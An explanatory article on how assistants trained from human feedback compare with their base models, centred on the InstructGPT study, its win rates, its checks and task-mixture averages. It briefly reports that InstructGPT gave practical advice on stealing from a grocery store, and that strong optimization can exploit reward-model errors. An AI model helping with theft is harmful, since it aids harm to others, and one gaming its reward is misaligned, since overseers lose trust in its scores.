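# Why assistants trained from human feedback outperform their base models on mixed tasks, and what the evidence leaves open

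## Base models, assistants and training from human feedback

A language model is a computer program that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a computer draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Training runs the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This lowers the average of −log p(next token | tokens so far) over the text. A model with only this training is called a base model. One example is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

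Assistants such as ChatGPT start as base models, which developers then train further to carry out requests. All training after the first stage is called post-training. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. On a broad mixture of requests, people preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's by a wide margin. The cause of that preference, and how evenly it holds across kinds of task, are still partly unknown.

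### How a capable model can ignore a simple request

One prompt in the InstructGPT study contains a definition of "serendipity" and an instruction to use the word in a sentence. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, produced three new definitions, including "Serendipity means to be happy with what you have", and repeated the instruction after each, but never wrote the sentence. InstructGPT restated the definition, which the prompt didn't request, and then wrote about a woman named Lori who stumbled on the perfect job.

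GPT-3's output answers the request poorly, but it is a fairly good prediction of the text that would follow, because a web page with one vocabulary exercise probably has more further down. A textbook passage reproduced in O'Connor's *Instructions and Alignment* (2025) gives a shorter example, in which an early GPT model was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and continued in English that the small dog crossed the road. Ouyang and colleagues call the training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from doing what the user asks.

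The same base model can do much better when the prompt looks like a document that continues with an answer. In another sample, the prompt is a news article on the death of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, followed by three numbered questions. GPT-3 gave three numbered answers. It quoted Ginsburg's last statement correctly but named the wrong source for the announcement of her death. InstructGPT got the source right but garbled the statement. These are single samples. The researchers picked five prompts out of fifteen to show a range of tasks, and did not select among the answers.

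### Kinds of request and ways of prompting

OpenAI's researchers sorted the requests of their customers into ten use cases. Five of them carry most of the argument about whether the gains are general:

| Kind of request | What the model has to do | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Write new text to a description | Write a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach |
| Open question answering | Answer from what it learned in training | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
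| Closed question answering | Answer from material inside the prompt | A short story, then: what is its moral? |
| Classification | Put a text into a category or on a scale | Rate from 1 to 10 how sarcastic this text is |
| Extraction | Pick out all items of one kind from a text | List all course titles in this table |

The remaining use cases are brainstorming, chat, rewriting, summarization and "other". The categories are loosely defined. For example, one illustrative prompt for closed question answering is a multiple-choice question about the shape of the earth that lists the options but gives no evidence for any of them.

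A user can put any of these requests in two ways. A zero-shot prompt states only the request. A few-shot prompt first gives some worked examples, such as two tweets with the sentiment of each written underneath, followed by a third tweet and a blank. The examples don't change the model's parameters, but they turn the request into a pattern to continue, which a base model does well. A base model therefore performs much better with a good few-shot prompt than with a bare instruction, so any comparison depends a good deal on which one it is given.

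### The three steps of the InstructGPT method

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, to write good answers to about 13,000 training prompts. Some of the prompts came from customers, and the labelers wrote the rest. Training then raises the probability of each token in the written answers, much as in pretraining. After one pass over the data, the model began to overfit, meaning it got worse at predicting answers it had not seen. Ouyang and colleagues still trained it for 16 passes because people preferred the output of the longer-trained model.

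**A reward model.** Labelers next ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one prompt yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. The researchers used these to train a second model, with 6 billion parameters, that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). For a pair in which the labeler preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, the loss is

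−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss calculation subtracts the losing answer's score from the winning answer's score, converts the difference into a probability that the winner wins, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the winner scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and the researchers shifted them so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

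Reward models are moderately good at predicting what people prefer. In a test with five groups of labelers, they agreed with the choices of people outside their training data 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the people whose choices they were trained on.

**Reinforcement learning.** In the last step the SFT model writes answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person labels anything at this stage. Writing π_RL for the model in training and π_SFT for the model it started from, the goal is to maximize the average of

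r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)).

The left-hand term is the reward. The other term is a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. Averaged over the model's own answers, it equals β times the KL divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The researchers included the penalty because a reward model only approximates people's preferences, and strong enough optimization will produce answers that score well because of the reward model's errors.

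They set β at 0.02, which makes the penalty small. If training makes an answer 100 times as likely as it was under the SFT model, the penalty is 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09 points of reward. A lead of 0.09 points corresponds to a predicted preference of only 52 to 48, so a small improvement in reward can outweigh the penalty for a large change in behavior.

The version OpenAI called InstructGPT adds a term to the training objective that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text. Without this term, scores on several public benchmarks dropped. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

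Labelers compared answers again to measure the result, this time on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 was 85%, where 50% would mean that the judges had no overall preference. A win rate depends on the opponent, the judges and the prompts. It does not measure how much better the winning answers were, so a model whose answers were slightly nicer to read every time would score 100%.

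### Post-training in 2025 and 2026

Developers have changed the recipe a lot since then. According to *WildTrace* (2026), a typical one now combines SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning. Like the reward model, DPO uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. Its loss has the same form as the one above, with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) in place of the score r(x, y), where π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the SFT model. Training directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

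The training signal has changed too. In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human labeler and judges the answers. For tasks with a checkable result, developers can instead use a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests, and the outcome is the reward. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Companies mostly keep their training methods private, so the best place to see all this at work is an open model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, with versions of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and released the data. The base model already differs from GPT-3 because the developers mixed in instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning late in pretraining, to prepare for the later stages. A base model of this kind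 has been trained on many requests followed by answers.

They made a reasoning model, Think, and a conversational one, Instruct, from this base. Instruct went through SFT on about 2.15 million prompts, more than 150 times as many as InstructGPT used. Many of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and other language models, including GPT-4.1, wrote much of the answer text. Instruct started from the SFT version of Think because *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that this improved its mathematics and code without making its answers longer. The same study estimates that generating synthetic data took about 4.9 million GPU hours.

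For DPO, the developers needed pairs of a better and a worse answer for about 260,000 prompts. For many pairs, a large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the large model is better overall. GPT-4.1 judged further pairs. The gain from DPO seems to come from the contrast between the answers. When Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT of a 7-billion-parameter version of Think on the large model's answers, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a rejected one, raised it to 72.9.

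The reinforcement learning stage uses about 172,000 prompts. Programs check the mathematics, the code and explicit constraints such as a required format, while a language model grades open-ended chat on a scale from 0 to 1. The algorithm builds on group relative policy optimization, which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The developers dropped the KL penalty, a step they describe as common practice by then, and reported no resulting instability.

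People wrote many of the prompts, and human preferences probably also reach the model indirectly, through the models that judge and write answers, which had post-training of their own. People also chose between finished candidate models. In the Olmo team's informal "vibe tests", staff almost always preferred the version with shorter answers, and the team kept that version at the DPO stage although it scored lower on mathematics.

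The order of the stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the released checkpoints of several open models. OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, whereas Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO and had a separate alignment stage at the end. One branch of Olmo 3 skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

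Different stages also improve different abilities, and a later stage can reverse some of an earlier one's gains. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct scored 8.2% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, after SFT, 23.3% after DPO and 57.9% after reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges chat answers against those of a reference model, its win rate rose from 42.2% to 69.7% with DPO, then fell to 59.8% after reinforcement learning. Comparing a recent assistant with its base model measures the combined effect of all these stages, so researchers need scores from each stage to tell how much of the gap comes from training on preferences, human or otherwise. Outsiders usually cannot separate these effects for commercial assistants, whose training data O'Connor notes is proprietary.

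## The InstructGPT experiment and its main result

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's contractors would prefer answers from a GPT-3 trained on contractors' feedback to answers from GPT-3 with only its pretraining. They used prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's website. This was a fairly narrow test, but their abstract describes the result more broadly, as a way of aligning models with what users want "on a wide range of tasks". How far the result supports that description depends on who wrote the prompts, who judged the answers and what the trained model was compared with.

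### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI sells access to its models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send a prompt and get text back. Customers could also type prompts by hand on a web page called the Playground. The researchers used only Playground prompts, because a notice there could warn people that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The mixture of prompts therefore comes from people trying the models out, and may differ from what their finished products sent.

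The customers had written these prompts for an early version of InstructGPT trained only with supervised learning. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the results, gives January 2021 as that version's release date. Training it had required instructions, which users of plain GPT-3 rarely wrote, so labelers made them up. Some were arbitrary tasks, some came with several worked examples, and the rest were based on uses that people had described when applying for API access.

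The researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most about 200 from any one customer. They then assigned whole customers, rather than single prompts, to the training, validation and test sets. Otherwise, if a customer had sent fifty variants of one request for an advertisement, some could have ended up in the training set and others in the test set, and the model could have done well by partly memorizing them. The test set has 3,196 prompts, an average of 1.81 per customer, so it covers roughly 1,770 customers and a few heavy users don't dominate it.

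| Purpose | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |
| Test | 0 | 3,196 | 3,196 |

Labelers wrote 89% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning. These prompts are less varied than that percentage implies, because the researchers made several training items from one instruction by pairing it with different sets of worked examples. The supervised prompts are also long, with a median of 324 tokens, against 49 in the test set. The prompts for reinforcement learning, with a median of 62, are much closer in length to the test prompts. This closer match may explain some of the advantage that reinforcement learning showed over supervised training, but the study has no experiment that separates its effect from that of the training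 method.

### What customers asked for

Labelers sorted the customer prompts in the reward-model data into the ten use cases. Ouyang and colleagues report that the prompts for reinforcement learning had a similar distribution.

| Use case | Share of prompts | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | 52 |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | 18 |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 36 |
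| Chat | 8.4% | 240 |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | 99 |
| Summarization | 4.2% | 284 |
| Classification | 3.5% | 124 |
| Other | 3.5% | 72 |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | 166 |
| Extraction | 1.9% | 149 |

Generation and brainstorming, where many answers can be good, make up about 57% of the mixture. Classification, closed question answering and extraction together make up 8%, slightly less than chat alone. A language classifier labeled about 96% of the texts as English, and the researchers suspect the true share is 99% or more.

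The categories describe what customers wanted but not how they phrased their requests. About a quarter of the reward-model prompts contained an explicit constraint, such as a maximum length. Around 15% started a text for the model to continue, which is the format that suits a base model best.

### The judges and the models

OpenAI hired about 40 labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and the people who produced the training data also judged the finished models. OpenAI selected them with a screening test in which they flagged sensitive texts, ranked answers to customer prompts and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels on flagging and ranking, and an average grade of 6 out of 7 for the replies. OpenAI therefore chose its judges partly because they agreed with its researchers, who also answered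 the labelers' questions in a shared chat room during the project.

When labelers produced training data, they put helpfulness to the user above everything else. In the final evaluation, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, and in borderline cases to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. InstructGPT was therefore judged by a somewhat different standard from the one behind its reward model, which, if anything, should have made it harder for InstructGPT to win.

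The experiment covered three model sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. At each size, labelers saw answers from five versions:

- GPT-3 with the customer's prompt and nothing else
- GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix, the same one in front of every customer's prompt
- the SFT model
- the PPO model without the extra term for predicting pretraining text
- InstructGPT itself, which is the PPO model with that term

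All the models have GPT-3's architecture, and those of the same size started from the same pretrained parameters, so any difference between models of the same size must come from the later training or the prefix. However, the comparison between SFT and PPO does not fully isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because PPO started from a separate supervised model. That model had made two passes over the demonstrations with some pretraining text mixed in, while the SFT model in the comparison had made 16 passes without pretraining text.

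To put all versions on one scale, the researchers measured each one's win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which performed near the middle of the group. Labelers also graded every answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it attempted the right task. To save money, the researchers usually had only one labeler judge each comparison.

### How often people preferred InstructGPT

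At the largest size, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answer to GPT-3's 85 ± 3% of the time, and to the answer of GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix 71 ± 4% of the time (95% confidence intervals). If the intervals come from the ordinary formula for a proportion, each is based on about 500 independent comparisons, which is plenty for the overall result but not many to divide among ten use cases. Ouyang and colleagues report preferences only for the mixture as a whole.

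The prefix, a few worked examples, closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT without further training, as measured by the reward model's formula. InstructGPT's win rate was 85% against GPT-3 alone and 71% against GPT-3 with the prefix. Those rates are odds of 5.7 to 1 and 2.4 to 1, which correspond to score differences of 1.73 and 0.90 in the formula.

The two PPO models consistently ranked first, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with the prefix, and GPT-3 with the bare prompt. The pretraining term made little difference to preferences. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks, improved it only about as much as adding the prefix did.

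In the most quoted result, labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is about 135 times as large. Ouyang and colleagues write that this held even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prefix. From this they concluded that human feedback had improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in size had, at least for their customers' requests, and that spending on alignment was for the moment a better investment than training larger models.

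The small model probably did better because an answer to the request, even a thin one, beats fluent text that doesn't answer it, and GPT-3 often produced the latter on this mixture of tasks. The small model had not caught up in knowledge, since its training could not have given it most of what a 175-billion-parameter model learns in pretraining. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size, although the larger InstructGPT models did better than the GPT-3 models of their size.

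### What was better about the answers

The labelers' answers to the yes-or-no questions give some idea of why they chose as they did. Across all three model sizes combined, they judged that InstructGPT attempted the right task, obeyed explicit constraints such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less", and used language fit for a customer assistant more often than GPT-3. On closed-domain tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, labelers found made-up content in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's.

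One in five is still a lot, and InstructGPT could get the form of an answer right but its content wrong. In one prompt, a labeler supplied a news article on unemployment and asked for one positive and one negative trend, each as a bullet point starting with a capital letter and ending with a period. GPT-3 followed none of these instructions and continued the article, adding invented statistics and a quotation. InstructGPT produced two correctly formatted bullet points, but the first suggested that recent job gains had been greater than in earlier months, when according to the article the pace had slowed.

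Another prompt asked for a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The labeler's answer just listed the ingredients. GPT-3 wrote the next line of the recipe, with an oven temperature and a baking time. InstructGPT wrote much the same line and then gave a list, but it included quantities that the recipe didn't contain, such as a pound of beef and a quarter cup of ketchup. A judge could reasonably prefer InstructGPT's answer and also mark it as containing made-up content. The preference rate can therefore rise a long way while the rate of made-up content remains high.

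The gain in obeying constraints is also limited. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that performance got worse when a request combined several constraints, such as one for a list of ten movies made in the 1930s and set in France. InstructGPT could also accept a false premise. When a prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer gave several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, and then added that no hard scientific evidence supported them. GPT-3's reply, which described socks as tasting of enlightenment, was no better.

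### Toxicity and bias

The announcement's opening sentence describes the new models as "more truthful and less toxic". The result for toxicity is more conditional than that. The researchers gave the models openings of sentences from a public dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, and had an automatic scorer rate the continuations from 0 to 1. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be "polite, respectful, and unbiased", and with an instruction to use "maximally biased and offensive language". The average scores for the largest models were:

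| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, training made no difference. With the respectful one, InstructGPT's score was 16% lower than GPT-3's, and by the study's headline figure it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. With the offensive one, its score was 40% higher. Human raters, who compared the models on 1,729 of the openings with and without the respectful instruction, also found an advantage only when the instruction was there. (The researchers deliberately included many toxic openings, so the absolute levels are higher than ordinary use would produce.)

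The simplest reading is that InstructGPT became better at following instructions, which lowers toxicity when it is told to be respectful and raises it when it is told to be abusive. One of the study's samples fits this reading. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 wrote more questions, including one about getting away with murder, while InstructGPT gave practical advice. Labelers had put helpfulness first during training, and the researchers had not yet trained the model to refuse anything.

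OpenAI notes that, on customers' own prompts, InstructGPT did not significantly reduce sexual or violent content, denigration of protected groups or encouragement of abuse, because such outputs were about equally rare for both models.

For bias, the researchers used two public sets of sentence pairs, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. The sentences in a pair are identical except for a detail such as "he" or "she". The models assign a probability to each sentence, and the researchers rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1 and computed the entropy

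H = −P₁ log₂ P₁ − P₂ log₂ P₂.

A model that gives both sentences equal probability scores 1 bit, the maximum, and one that gives all the probability to a single sentence scores 0. On CrowS-Pairs, without an instruction, the largest GPT-3 and InstructGPT effectively tied, averaging 0.410 and 0.413 bits. A split of about 92 to 8 between the two sentences would give either value. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT fell to 0.243, equivalent to a split of about 96 to 4, while GPT-3 fell only to 0.362. On Winogender, the models also tied without the instruction, and InstructGPT's value was lower with it.

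Training did not improve scores on this measure, and asking for respect made them worse. But entropy measures only how strongly a model prefers one sentence over the other, so a model that always preferred the less stereotyped sentence would score as badly as one that always preferred the more stereotyped one. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the trained models may just be more certain of their outputs in general.

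### The researchers' checks

The 85% might reflect the judges' particular tastes, since the same forty people had ranked the answers used to train the model through reinforcement learning. To test this, OpenAI hired a second group of labelers from the same two vendors. These labelers produced no training data and took no screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group did, at every model size. The reward model was also only slightly less accurate at predicting the preferences of labelers outside its training data, which is further evidence that the result doesn't depend only on the first group's tastes.

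That is fairly good evidence against overfitting to individual people, but it doesn't establish that the preference holds beyond paid contractors of this kind. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. No one in either group had written the prompts, so the judges had to guess what each customer wanted. They marked the intent as unclear for 7.9% of the test prompts.

The researchers accepted that their choice of prompts also probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Customers had written the prompts for an early InstructGPT, so they were mostly direct instructions, which GPT-3 is weakest at following. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. These customers had learned to write prompts that suited it. They would start a numbered list with "Alfred" and "Theo" and leave the third line blank to get baby names, or paste in a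 text and add "I summarized the above as:" to get a summary.

InstructGPT also won on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues left out the few-shot prefix here, reasoning that these prompts already suited GPT-3. They report no significant change in the results, except that the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. This is probably the most valuable of the checks, because it rules out the explanation that GPT-3 lost only because the prompts were in an unsuitable format. It still has limits, since many of the prompts were rough, some had no discernible purpose (one illustrative example is the same line about a video game four times), and a prompt written for GPT-3 wasn't necessarily a good one.

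The prefix tests a related objection, that GPT-3 could have done the tasks on the original prompts if someone had shown it what an answer looks like. The win rate fell from 85% to 71%, so the objection is partly right. One fixed prefix for every kind of request helps less than examples chosen for the task, so the 71% figure doesn't show how well a carefully prompted GPT-3 would have done.

Splitting the data by customer addresses the concern that the test requests had appeared in InstructGPT's training data. It can't show how the model does on requests unlike any in training, because the test customers came from the same pool as the training customers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted API users from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the pool towards people with ties to the company.

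The study gives only examples of how InstructGPT handles unfamiliar kinds of requests. It could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, though both were rare in its training data. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 proposed three more story topics. InstructGPT wrote the story in French, though the frog passes through the Roman Forum on the way. When the same request was in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote the story mostly in English but called the frog "groda", the Swedish word for frog.

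In the code example, the researchers showed both models a short function and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave a roughly correct explanation. GPT-3 did answer the question in about half of the attempts, so the models differ partly in reliability. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior, but did not select among the outputs. The examples show that instruction following can extend beyond the tasks that people supervised, but the researchers did not measure how often it does or whether people would prefer the results at a rate close to 85%.

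### Whether anyone can repeat the experiment

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the original comparison. In the checklist for the conference version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues answered "No" to whether they had included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce the main results. The InstructGPT models available to customers also differed slightly from those in the experiment. According to a footnote in the announcement, they were trained on the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different training method", so outsiders' results with them are not strictly results about the models that won 85% of the comparisons.

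The original GPT-3 base models and the InstructGPT models are no longer available through OpenAI's API. OpenAI scheduled their withdrawal for January 4, 2024, and replaced them with newer models. The figures of 85% and 71% therefore rest on a single study by one company, which is unusually well documented but has not been replicated on the same models. Further evidence for the general claim has to come from other base models and the assistants built from them.

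## What an average over a task mixture can show

The 85% figure is an average. If use case i makes up a share p_i of the prompts, and InstructGPT wins a share w_i of the comparisons on it, the overall win rate is

W = Σ p_i w_i,

where the shares add up to 1. Ten more points on generation, which is 45.6% of the mixture, would raise W by 4.6 points. Ten more on extraction, at 1.9%, would raise it by 0.2. Ouyang and colleagues report no win rate for any single use case, but the formula sets some loose limits on what those win rates could have been.

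### What 85% leaves open

Classification, closed question answering and extraction together make up 8.0% of the prompts. Even if labelers had preferred GPT-3's answer on every one of them, InstructGPT could still have reached 85% overall by winning 92.4% of the other comparisons (0.85 / 0.92). If it had won every comparison on these three tasks, it would have needed to win 83.7% of the rest.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit for any use case. Its win rate is lowest when InstructGPT wins everything else, so

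w_i ≥ 1 − (1 − W) / p_i.

With W at 85%, the right-hand side is above zero only for a use case with more than 15% of the prompts, and generation is the only one that large. InstructGPT must have won at least 67% of the comparisons on generation. For each of the other nine use cases, taken one at a time, the overall figure sets no lower limit above zero. InstructGPT could have lost every comparison on open questions and still reached 85% by winning 97% of the rest. Against GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix, where W was 71%, the lower limit for generation drops to 36%, so InstructGPT could have lost most of those comparisons.

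The extreme cases are very unlikely. InstructGPT made up content about half as often as GPT-3 on closed-domain tasks, which would be hard to reconcile with losing all of them. But a win rate near 50% on classification or extraction is quite plausible and would barely change the average. If the rate on all three small use cases were 50% instead of 85%, W would be 2.8 points lower, which is less than the reported margin of error.

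A published breakdown might not have helped much either. If the result comes from about 500 comparisons, only around 40 concern these three use cases, and around ten concern extraction. At a true win rate of 85%, 40 comparisons give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The share of each use case in the test set is also uncertain, because labelers assigned use cases to the prompts in the reward-model data but not to those in the test set. Closed-domain tasks were 19.4% of the prompts for training the reward model but 11.8% of the test prompts. The test prompts were also shorter, averaging 115 tokens compared with 199. If classification, closed question answering and extraction shrank in the same proportion as closed-domain tasks, they made up about 4.9% of the test set, and InstructGPT could have lost on all of them while winning on 89% of the rest.

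Removing prompts with a shared opening probably lowered these shares further, because a company that sorts thousands of customer messages with one template sends thousands of prompts that begin the same way. The shares therefore reflect the variety of things people tried in the Playground better than the volume of work customers gave the models.

### An invented example

The second column below contains made-up numbers for an assistant that is much better than its base model at writing, clearly better at answering questions, and no better at classification or extraction. The third column shows InstructGPT's shares for these four kinds of request, with open and closed questions combined, rescaled to add up to 100%.

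| Kind of request | Win rate (invented) | InstructGPT's shares, rescaled | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 95% | 69.1% | 25% |
| Question answering | 85% | 22.7% | 25% |
| Classification | 50% | 5.3% | 25% |
| Extraction | 50% | 2.9% | 25% |
| **Overall win rate** | | **89%** | **70%** |

The assistant and its answers are the same in both cases, and only the task weights differ. A business that used it mainly to process documents, with 40% of its requests in classification, 40% in extraction and 10% in each of the other two tasks, would get an average of 58%.

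All three averages are correct. The 89% is the chance that a judge prefers the assistant's answer to a prompt drawn at random from this mixture, which is what a company serving those customers wants to know. It is a poor guide to whether the training helps with most kinds of task. Weighting each category equally comes closer to measuring that, but the result depends on how the categories are defined. Splitting generation into stories, advertisements and emails would count writing three times instead of once.

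### The comparison with academic task collections

The choice of mixture matters most when two kinds of training compete. To train versions of GPT-3 on the academic collections FLAN and T0, OpenAI's researchers used about a million examples from each, a small sample of T0's 96 million. To decide when to stop, they used their own reward model to score answers to customer prompts, and in both cases they chose the version that had seen 896,000 examples. This was generous to the FLAN and T0 models because it favored the versions most likely to please the labelers. On FLAN, the score levelled off after 400,000 examples, so more of the same data would probably not have helped.

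Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time. The SFT model also beat FLAN about 70% of the time and T0 about 73% of the time, although its training set had fewer than 13,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning therefore can't be the whole reason for InstructGPT's lead.

These win rates don't fit on a single scale. InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73% of the time, and the SFT model beat the FLAN model 70% of the time. Under the reward model's formula, InstructGPT should then have beaten the FLAN model about 87% of the time, but it did so only 78% of the time. Averaging over a mixture can cause a shortfall like this. If judges chose at random on half of the prompts and always ranked InstructGPT first, the SFT model second and the FLAN model third on the other half, the higher-ranked model would win 75% of the time in every pairing,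 including InstructGPT against FLAN. Training may likewise have mattered much more on some of the real prompts than on others, though noise in the labels could explain some of the gap.

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for InstructGPT's lead. First, academic datasets concentrate on tasks that a program can score, such as classification, question answering and to some extent summarization and translation. But classification and question answering were only about 18% of what customers wanted, while generation and brainstorming were about 57%. Second, academic datasets rarely contain inputs as varied as those of real users.

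Both reasons are plausible, but they explain only why InstructGPT won on this mixture. InstructGPT could have lost to the FLAN model on every classification and question-answering prompt and still achieved this result by winning about 96% of the rest. Unlike the FLAN model, InstructGPT had trained on prompts from the same pool of customers as the test, and on the preferences of the same labelers. A test made of academic tasks with short, checkable answers would have favored the FLAN model.

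To find out which training is better in general, researchers would need to test both models on prompts from a source that neither training set drew on, and report results for each kind of task. They would also need to vary the training prompts and the training method separately, since InstructGPT differed from the FLAN model in both. Ouyang and colleagues expect the most broadly capable instruction follower to be one trained on both kinds of data.

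### What people ask of assistants now

The task mixture behind the 85% figure dates from around 2021, when people had to apply for access to OpenAI's models. ChatGPT now has more than a billion users, and their requests differ from those in the mixture.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues ran an automated classifier over a representative sample of consumer conversations for their 2025 working paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarizes the shares: practical guidance was about 29%, information seeking had grown from 14% to 24%, and writing had fallen from 36% to 24%. A related United Nations University article, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, reports that only 4.2% of messages involved programming.

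The categories don't match the ten use cases of 2021. "Writing" in the newer scheme includes editing, translation, summaries and fiction, so its nearest equivalent is generation, rewriting and summarization combined, which made up 56% of OpenAI's prompts. By that rough comparison, writing's share has fallen by more than half. Practical guidance has no counterpart and would probably have been split between open question answering and brainstorming. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the announcement of the same study, also divides messages by purpose. Users wanted information or advice in 49% of messages and wanted the model to produce something in 40%. The remaining 11% were mostly personal reflection and play.

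The shares also depend on whose messages the researchers count. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scheme to 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Writing was the largest topic, most requests asked the model to produce something, and a majority of conversations were classed as work-related, compared with about 30% of use in OpenAI's study. The difference may have less to do with nationality than with WildChat's users, who received free access in exchange for sharing their conversations and may differ from ordinary customers in any country. A separate paper, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In its Indian sample, 18.5% of conversations were for work, compared with 27% globally, which the paper links to a younger group with more students.

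Coding's share of use varies most. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that coding made up 36% of its sample from Claude.ai, its chat product, about nine times coding's share of ChatGPT's consumer messages. It was still the top use in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. *State of AI* (2025) reports that programming rose from 11% of tokens in May 2025 to around 50% in November on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

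Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes coding as moving from Claude.ai into more automated use through the company's API. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and technical work made up about a sixth. Those figures exclude Claude Code, the company's coding agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands or editing files as it goes). OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) similarly excludes the company's own agent, Codex, along with business accounts, so its figures probably understate business and technical use.

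How much agent work there is depends on the unit. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared Codex with ChatGPT over four weeks ending in June 2026:

| Accounts | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizational | 17.3% | 63.3% |
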